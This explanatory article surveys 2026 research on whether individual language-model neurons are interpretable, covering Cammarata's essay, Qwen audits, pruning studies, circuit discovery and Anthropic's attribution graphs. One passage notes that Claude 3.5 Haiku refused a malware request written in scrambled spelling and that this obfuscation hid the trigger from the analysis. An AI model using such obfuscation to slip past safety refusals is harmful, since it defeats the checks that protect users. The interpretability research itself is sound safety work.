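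The finished neuron looks like a spelling detector that also responds, for no visible reason, to a phrase about home repairs, but a researcher who had watched it develop would see that each step followed from the one before. This idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He says they too were expanding in reasonable ways to cover closely related features.

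A neuron's job can spread a long way through small steps. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that might start with yellow rapeseed flowers, spread to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step is plausible, but a chain of plausible steps could connect nearly any two things, so a fair test would need a control. For example, judges could see a neuron's original job alongside one of its real offshoots and one taken from a different neuron. If they could not tell which offshoot was real, the account of how the neuron's job spread would explain very little.

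Bricken and colleagues' calculation with four contexts showed why training might give one neuron several jobs, related or not. Recursive generalization is compatible with this, but adds the claim that a neuron takes on jobs close to what it already does, because training changes weights in small steps. However, the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' very sparse models responded to things the researchers considered unrelated. Either the researchers missed the connections, or some networks do combine unrelated things.

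A neuron's history during training could help a tool describe it. A tool given only the finished neuron has to guess what "iy" and "do it yourself" have in common. With copies of the model saved during training, it could find the intermediate step, "diy", and write a description that explains both. Developers would have to keep and share these copies, and many release only the finished model.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

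Cammarata's evidence from language models comes mainly from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. His estimates are for neuron poles:

| Judgement | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He reports similar results for ordinary and mixture-of-experts models, up to the size of Kimi K3. In 2023, the automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But that project tested how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from a short description, whereas the new estimate concerns whether the things a pole responds to belong together. A pole could have one main job that has yet to be described, or several jobs that a description captures accurately.

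Cammarata gives several reasons to be careful with the 90%. The figure changes with depth in the network and with what counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. It also depends heavily on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Including weaker activations adds more of these related things, and at some point a judge may decide the neuron has a second job.

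The software can also be wrong. It reported apparently unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but the neuron was often responding because the next word was going to be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text as context. Cammarata says such cases almost always turn out this way when he looks at them closely. In the sets he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

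Cammarata notes that those samples were relatively small. If he had looked at 100 neurons, a result of 97 would be compatible with a true share from about 91% to 99%. Judges who expect neurons to make sense may also make the opposite of the *Titanic* error and accept a theme that isn't there, as a reader might have accepted "mentions of stability" for the Llama neuron that was responding to spelling. Cammarata treats the score as a broad indication, and included it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

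If 2–4% of poles were also unexplained in large models, that would be 210,000 to 420,000 poles in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 10 to 20 million in Kimi K3. These poles might be unimportant, or they might include the parts that matter most for some rare behaviour. We can't tell from these percentages which is true, because the audit doesn't weight poles by their effect on the model's output.

### The reaction

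The essay spread quickly. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon called it an important moment in the history of science and said alignment could now become a "normal science". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. At the time, OpenAI and Goodfire were discussing an acquisition or partnership. Goodfire therefore had something to gain from optimism about neurons, though it also develops tools for the opposite approach, including VPD.

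Several researchers were unpersuaded. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their objections, which MIT Technology Review collected alongside an interview with Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata would partly accept the first point, since he calls the essay a working hypothesis. The second is more doubtful, because if neurons are readable, researchers get a usable set of parts from the network itself. They don't have to train a dictionary, and they avoid the errors that come from replacing real activations with reconstructed ones. But tracing how the parts interact would still be just as much work.

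Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture and that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, because Cammarata is counting poles whose activity makes sense. Even if every pole had a name, researchers would still need to know how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so Hilton's figure is best read as an expert's judgement that almost everything is still unknown.

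Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture of interpretability. He also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The word can mean anything from having a plausible label to allowing an accurate prediction of what happens when someone removes the neuron. Cammarata's percentages support the weaker meaning, but many of the people excited about the work online assumed something closer to the stronger one.

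Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far. He sees the findings as good news but not a full solution, and thinks it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He was more confident when a reader asked whether the approach would work on future models that are not transformers. He said yes, and added that better-performing models are easier to interpret.

### From image networks to language models

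If Cammarata is right about both InceptionV1 cases, superposition loses its two most famous examples, but the hypothesis could still be true even if people first believed it for bad reasons. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks store more features than they have dimensions, and that result doesn't depend on the InceptionV1 cases. The misreadings would, however, show that skilled researchers can mistake a limitation of their tools for a property of the network, which is a good reason to look again at language models.

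The debate over InceptionV1 is about neurons, but in a transformer, superposition is most likely to occur in the residual stream. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so results about it can't rule out superposition in a transformer's. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 5.24 million neurons write to a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, or 2,560 neurons per dimension. At most 2,048 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap unless nearly all of them write combinations of the same few thousand things.

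In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) combines both views: she expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not in its neurons. One of her reasons is noise. Two random directions in the Qwen model's stream have a dot product of about 0.02, so if 100 unrelated features of strength 1 are present, their combined interference with any one reading is typically about 0.02 × √100, or 0.2. A neuron can tolerate that by ignoring weak signals. If the neurons also stored overlapping features, every layer would add more interference, and Linsefors thinks the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra storage.

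Linsefors also points to VPD, which found fewer active subcomponents in a small model's MLP layers than those layers have neurons. If each neuron did several unrelated jobs, we might expect a method for separating mechanisms to find more parts than neurons. This result comes from only one small model, and she limits her claim to networks near full capacity.

Earlier evidence from language models was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect properties of the text from a limited number of neurons. If a classifier does well with a single neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the property, but if it needs several, the model has spread the property across them. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to be dedicated to one property. The early layers used small combinations of neurons to represent many features, which the researchers interpreted as superposition.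 Cammarata might reply that those neurons were related in ways the classifiers could not reveal, but he would have to show this for the early layers of language models, because the evidence from curve detectors does not settle the question there.

The choice of text could also affect the answer. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both of Goodfire's posts, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work interesting and well thought through, but points out that researchers began reverse-engineering transformers partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside the training data. A neuron that has one clear function on ordinary text may do something else on the unusual inputs that worry safety researchers. According to testingthewaters, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

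Direct measurements on language models are therefore stronger evidence than the InceptionV1 cases. Those from November 2026 mostly support Cammarata's narrow claim about neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But neurons are only one kind of part. Even Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said on Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need different tools for different parts. He considers the MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already. He expects the residual stream to need a method that finds groups of related directions, such as several that together represent a rabbit, and attention to need a way of dividing up the weights.

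## How well do neuron descriptions hold up when they are measured?

Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job came from people and software judging samples of neurons. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, followed it with measurements. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for three problems that could have made studying neurons hopeless. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, a neuron might take extreme values on texts too varied for any short description to cover, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly.

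### How many activations can the model do without?

Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 expert neurons with the strongest activations out of the 4,096 that a token uses in each layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. This reduced the total across all layers from 163,840 to 12,800 and raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which is about 6% of the time. This matters for automated tools because descriptions mostly cover strong activations. If weak activations contributed much to what the model does, even a perfect account of the strong ones would leave that contribution unexplained.

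However, the 2.9% increase in loss is an average, so the increase could be much larger on a few tokens. Suppose the loss starts at 2, so that it rises by 0.058. If it rises equally on every token, a correct next token that had a probability of 50% now has one of about 47%. But the average rise would also be 0.058 if the loss rose by 5.8 on the one token in 100 where the weak activations were needed and didn't change on the rest. The probability of a correct token there would drop from 50% to about 0.15%.

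Some weak activations may matter in this way. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations. These are presumably the activations, usually small, of neurons whose gate and up values are both negative.

The experiment also left the attention heads and the shared expert unchanged. Because the shared expert processes every token, it may do general work that partly makes up for the loss of the other neurons.

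The same kind of pruning initially did more harm in Google's Gemma 3 4B, a model without experts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the strongest neurons, the model's predictions were poor. After they trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced each layer's output more exactly. Some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

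### One job or several?

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by examining the circuits it takes part in. They traced which earlier neurons drive it in a given context and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar traces into "modes". They report that most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the others. The rest have a few modes, and the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

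This method groups two texts together if the network handles them in the same way, so nobody has to see what the *Titanic* and steam engines have in common. But the count still depends on how different two traces must be before the software separates them. The result also doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a majority can be anything above half, and his figure was for neuron poles in a different model.

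A method that groups traces might also find few modes in anything it examines. Tigges and colleagues therefore included baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. If neurons are natural units, a random direction should be harder to describe because it cuts across many of them. If the random directions had equally few modes, that result would come from the method, as the good description scores did for autoencoder features from untrained transformers. The team sums up this part of its work by calling neurons "atomic units of computation".

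A neuron's dominant mode can hide a rare one. One neuron in the study usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. The words "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters, and Colorado's eastern plains get many tornadoes, so this could be an example of a neuron starting to respond to something related, as Cammarata proposes. The description "Colorado" would be right almost every time. If one in 500 of the neuron's strong firings were for a tornado, about 90% of samples of 50 strong firings would include no tornadoes. Neither a description nor a test based on such a sample would reveal the second mode.

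Neurons in very small models can be much more mixed. *DUNE* (2026) describes three from one layer of Gemma 3 270M. The first responds to web styling and conversational prose, the second to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The researchers picked these neurons as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mixtures are. But the third neuron's automated description scored 0.93, the highest of the three, so a description can score well even when a neuron responds to more than one kind of text.

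### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and then write a description of it. A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text.

Random text makes this an easy test. A random passage is unlikely to be about anything related to Colorado, so a judge could reject it using a description as loose as "places in the American West". A passage about Utah would be harder to reject, and one about the Colorado potato beetle harder still. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent uses this stricter kind of comparison.

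A 95% success rate would also be less impressive outside the test, where strong firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong on 5% of passages of either kind. Among 100,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 with strong firings and 4,995 of the others, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be real firings. That share would be higher if most of the judge's errors were missed firings rather than false alarms, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two.

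Scores for other models are lower. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar test on 100 neurons from each of several small models, where guessing would score 50%. Descriptions of neurons in an ordinary dense model led to correct classifications 60.5% of the time. In a model that predicted text equally well but allowed only a few neurons to fire at once, the figure was 86.6%. The difference between 60.5% and Goodfire's 95% could come from the size or design of the models, better descriptions, or easier test passages. The comparison between the two small models is more informative, and suggests that neurons are easier to describe when few fire at a time. A mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen's has some of this sparsity built in.

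Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much a part's readability depends on how strongly it activates. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, they tested whether the texts that activate one part can be told apart from those that activate another. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the features' scores. They found that a neuron's wider activity often forms several clusters, each of which is coherent.

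Neurons also missed some narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for parts that detect particular two-word phrases and found that the best-matching transcoder feature actually fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The figure was close to zero for neurons in dense models and 20.1% for those in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. So an accurate catalogue of neurons could still omit many of the specific things a model can recognise.

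In their last test of firing, Tigges and colleagues wrote new text from each description. These texts made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that causes the firing, not just a topic that happens to come up near it. But the test can't show that a description is complete, because someone told only about Colorado could write a passage that activates that neuron very strongly without mentioning a tornado.

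All these results also depend on the choice of text. testingthewaters proposes testing the descriptions on harder material, including gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. The same post suggests judging an explanation's usefulness by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

### Repairing an ablated neuron

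Tigges and colleagues also ran their repair test, which replaces an ablated neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, the simulated activations undid 73% of the repairable damage.

The 73% score is a share of the best possible result in this test, which may not undo all the damage from ablating a neuron. If ablation does 10 units of damage and the best possible result would undo 8 of them, a score of 73% means that the description undid 5.8 units and left 4.2. The score also covers only strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

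This test measures how well a description predicts the neuron's firing more than how well it explains the effects of that firing. The description supplies one number for each token, and the model multiplies that number by the neuron's real output vector and passes the result to its real later layers. A description could therefore undo all of the damage without describing what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

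The damage from an ablation may also have little to do with the content of the text. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 influential neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on, and there was no sign that it removed information about specific capitals. A simulator could repair this kind of damage by always predicting each neuron's average activation, so any repair score is easier to interpret next to the score of a simulator that does only that.

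### What a neuron adds

Two weeks after Goodfire's paper, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a study of neurons' outputs. They interpreted the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates internal activations into the words they tend to lead to.

This approach simplifies the problem because a neuron has only one output vector. The neuron's activation can change the vector's size and flip its sign, but can't otherwise change its direction. For example, the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" in texts about both password-cracking and the Bible, and can't push it towards "password" in the first and "Gospel" in the second.

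The sign still matters. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it effectively subtracts its output vector. The words that the vector promotes are therefore the ones the neuron makes less likely, and an automated tool that listed only those words would get the neuron's effect backwards.

Neurons could still be tangled on the output side if single vectors often mixed unrelated concepts. If the vector for "John" also contained "refrigerator", the neuron would promote both words each time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap found this kind of mixture in only about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

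This is some of the best evidence that neurons are cleaner than they look from the texts that activate them. But the method detects concepts by finding words for them, so it could miss that a neuron is mixed if one part of the mixture has no word, such as a signal about position in the text. Anthropic also reported in October that some of the text positions the lens averages over are very noisy, and presented an improved version that mostly discards the worst ones.

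Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing throughout the model. If each layer represented concepts in its own way, a tool would have to translate between layers before it could compare the output of a neuron in layer 10 with the input to a neuron in layer 25. The researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. A single vocabulary may therefore work for most of a catalogue, which would make connections between distant neurons much easier to interpret.

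Third, the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which supports the old observation that facts are spread across many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it through several interpretable paths.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests these readings in practice. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their most activating texts, their automated descriptions and the J-lens, without training anything on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The researchers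 selected a neuron for the effect they expected and often got it, which goes beyond predicting when the neuron fires.

### Twenty-three more models

Goodfire's figures for pruning activations come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tried the same approach on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token uses all the neurons, and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each model, inneratom-ai allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%, as in Goodfire's experiment, and measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token.

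Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the other three dense families:

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
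| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share helps a tool that describes only strong activations, because the tool can ignore a larger part of a larger model. But the rising number makes it harder to explain a whole prediction. At 20 words per neuron, describing 286,000 neurons would take 5.7 million words for a single token, without explaining how the neurons affect one another.

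Two things make this trend look somewhat worse than it is. The method keeps the strongest activations, which are not always the most important, so a better way of choosing might need fewer neurons. A 2.9% limit on the rise in loss is also stricter for a larger model, because its loss is lower to begin with. The limit allows a rise of 0.087 for a small model with a loss of, say, 3, but only 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2.

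inneratom-ai also counted the neurons in the shared expert of the model that Goodfire tested. The 320 neurons that Goodfire kept in each layer are 7.8% of the 4,096 in the chosen experts. Adding the shared expert's 512 neurons, all of which stayed on, gives 832 out of 4,608, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all these neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. That is about 22,000 neurons per token, compared with 12,800 by Goodfire's count. The model can therefore still do without most of its neurons on any given token, but the share is about 88% rather than 92.2%.

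In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted among experts, rather than from the neurons themselves. The neurons' strongest activations fell on a few distinct tokens only when inneratom-ai limited the analysis to tokens that the router (the part that assigns tokens to experts) sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron that responds to any opening bracket would look like a Python specialist if it received only Python code. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

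The post is pseudonymous and was inneratom-ai's first on the forum LessWrong. It invited criticism, especially from Goodfire, but had no comments by the day after it appeared. Its figures are consistent with each other. A 36-fold rise in the number of neurons, combined with the fall in the share, gives a 20-fold rise in the number needed, and the 18% follows from the size of the shared expert. The models are open and the method is simple, so other people can repeat it. The Gemma trend would hold despite sizeable errors, but Granite's 1.4-fold increase might not, and the result about routers is based on only two models.

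Despite the post's title, none of this contradicts Cammarata's main claim that the things a neuron responds to belong together. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs at once, and a model could need 286,000 per token even if each had a single clear function. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly. That study could settle more than the pruning results, particularly if the labellers have no stake in the answer.

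### Which of the five levels do these results reach?

The descriptions clearly reach the first level, naming, and for strong activations they largely reach the second, predicting firing. A reader should now be able to use a good description to predict which texts will strongly activate a typical Qwen neuron. The predictions will be less reliable for moderate activations, texts that almost fit the description, and any second, rarer pattern that the neuron responds to.

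The evidence is mixed at the third level, predicting what happens when someone removes a neuron. A neuron's output vector often shows what it pushes the model towards, but the effect of removing the neuron also depends on whether other neurons do the same job. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that help the model follow "an" with a word starting with a vowel. The model's first choice after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but removing these neurons changes it to "crucial".

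The researchers then switched off nearly all the other neurons in those layers and tried every combination of the six. They scored each combination by how far the model's predictions moved from the original, with 0 meaning no change. The score was 0.06 with all six neurons, 4.56 with none, and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one missing. Even the strongest neuron, which prevented most of the change when it was the only one left, could be removed with little effect while the other five remained. In a different group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the score from 0.05 to 7.37. Accurate descriptions of each neuron would not have shown which of these removals was harmless.

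Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits suggest that the fourth level, explaining a part's role in one behaviour, is achievable for some narrow tasks. But a set of neurons that controls an answer may not be the only one that does. In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

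Yavuz tried similar two-step questions on three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion weights. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, in this case "Simba". This changed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases. The groups had much weaker effects on other questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the change alone. An explanation that correctly names one set of neurons may therefore omit another that can produce the same change.

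Shilov and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of a model's behaviour small groups of neurons can explain. They searched for groups of up to 128 neurons that were both necessary for a prediction and enough to stand in for all the others in at least one layer. They found one for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. Most of the groups handled common phrases or made particular words less likely. Groups that retrieved information or did computation accounted for only 2.9% of the prompts covered. The researchers searched only at the last token position, so they would have missed groups that work across several positions, and the true share could be higher.

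The fifth level, accounting for the whole model, is still far off. The repair test replaces one neuron's activations while the rest of the network runs as usual. A much harder test would replace all 12,800 strong activations behind a single token with values predicted from descriptions. Small errors might cancel out, or they might build up from layer to layer until the model's output made no sense. Even if the model passed this test, the attention heads would still need to be explained.

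## Can tools trace how the parts work together?

A list of accurate neuron descriptions may not show how a model reaches its answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might work out "Texas" and then find its capital. Another model might have memorised "Austin" as the answer for Dallas and activate its Texas neurons only because Texas is a related topic. Both models would have active neurons for Dallas, Texas and Austin, with the same descriptions, but changing "Texas" to another state inside the network would change the answer only in the first model.

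Nearby text isn't enough to explain why a neuron fires either, because attention can bring in information from much earlier. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each neuron's firing they could attribute to nearby tokens, using 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers.

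### Replacing one activation at a time

Researchers first traced circuits in language models with activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a part's activation with the one it has when the model runs on a different prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 Small. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model gives two-digit numbers above 17 a higher probability than lower ones. To find the parts that carry the "17", a researcher also runs the model with the first year changed to 1501, then copies one attention head's activation from that run into the original one. If this raises the probability of numbers below 17, the head was carrying information about the year.

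Finding a whole circuit this way takes a great many experiments, so Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), to run them. It starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each part, it tries to remove every incoming connection, or edge, by substituting what would have come along that edge on the altered prompt. It cuts the edge for good if

D(full model, circuit without the edge) − D(full model, circuit) < τ

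D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers choose the threshold τ.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the full model gives 80% to numbers above 17 and 20% to everything else, and that τ is 0.01. D starts at zero because no edges have been removed. Removing one edge changes the split to 78% and 22%. D is now 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.78) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.22), or about 0.001. The increase is smaller than τ, so ACDC cuts the edge. Removing another edge changes the split to 50% and 50% and raises D to about 0.19. That increase is larger than τ, so ACDC keeps the edge.

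On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Results on other tasks depended heavily on the altered prompts and on the measure of success, and the algorithm tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. The order of the tests can matter too. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one alone changes little, so ACDC cuts whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

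ACDC also has to run the model for every edge it tests. At 1,000 tests per second, checking each of the Qwen model's 13 trillion possible direct connections once would take more than 400 years. Most later methods therefore use gradients to estimate the effects. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the activations. Multiplying each gradient by its activation gives a rough estimate of how much removing that part would change the output.

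### Attribution graphs, step by step

The best-known circuits in a commercial model come from attribution graphs, each of which explains why the model produced one token after one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024.

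The researchers first build a replacement model, in which transcoder features take the place of the neurons. For Haiku, they used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The replacement is far from exact. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

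For a given prompt, the researchers calculate the transcoder's error at each layer and token position and add it back, so that the output matches the original exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

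They also freeze attention by recording where each head attends when the real model reads the prompt and treating those patterns as fixed. The influence of one feature on another, called the edge's strength, is then the sending feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "say Austin" feature needs an input above 2 to fire. If it receives 2.0 from Texas features, 1.2 from "say a capital" features and 0.3 from an error node, its total is 3.5 and it fires. Without the Texas features, the total is 1.5 and it does not fire.

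Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. It calculates each node's share of the input to the next. In the example, the input to "say Austin" totals 3.5, and Texas supplies 2.0 of that, or 57%. If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the answer, this path accounts for about 29% of the answer. The software multiplies the shares along each path, adds up the results over all paths, and drops the nodes with the least influence. The default setting removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

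The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers read the features' labels and manually group features that play the same role. For example, one prompt activated three features for the word "digital" in different contexts and capitalisations, but only the initial "D" mattered for the acronym the model was writing. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found that no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

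The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in the real model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running these tests, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

### From Dallas to Austin

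For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "say Austin". A second path runs from "capital" to "say a capital" and joins the first at "say Austin". Direct edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggest a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group in the real model, the Texas group weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" group, "say a capital" weakened and the Texas group hardly changed.

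In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital, so the result is strong evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step. Arora and colleagues found a neuron circuit in Llama with the same groups, without using a transcoder.

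Some circuits use a different method than a person would. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the approximate size of the answer, while another determines that its last digit is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Later features combine the two results into 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same because it came from the other path. A catalogue entry such as "numbers ending in 6" would not have shown that the model splits the calculation this way.

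### How often the graphs work, and what they cost

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are all successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

When a graph works, they report, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that understanding can take longer. If failed graphs take as long as successful ones, and one in four succeeds, each insight takes four to eight hours before testing. That is quick for research but too slow to cover the millions of prompts a commercial model answers.

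The graphs also describe individual connections less reliably than the case studies might suggest. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's predicted influence on another with the effect of ablating that feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

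The transcoder itself may cause some of this. A cross-layer feature can write to many layers at once, so it can skip steps that the real model takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph from ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph was easier to read, but it hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more serious case, in a toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. The usual penalty on feature activity can encourage this replacement. An auditor checking whether a model had gone through a particular intermediate step could therefore get the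 wrong answer from a graph that predicted the output perfectly. Swapping the intermediate step in the real model, as in the Dallas case, guards against this error.

Other groups have since rebuilt the method. A public library for the method first supported two open models with 1 to 2 billion weights and then added one with 4 billion, according to Neuronpedia.

### Tracing neurons directly

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoder features, but they chose which neurons to keep by discarding those with weak activations. Arora and colleagues instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, and their neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

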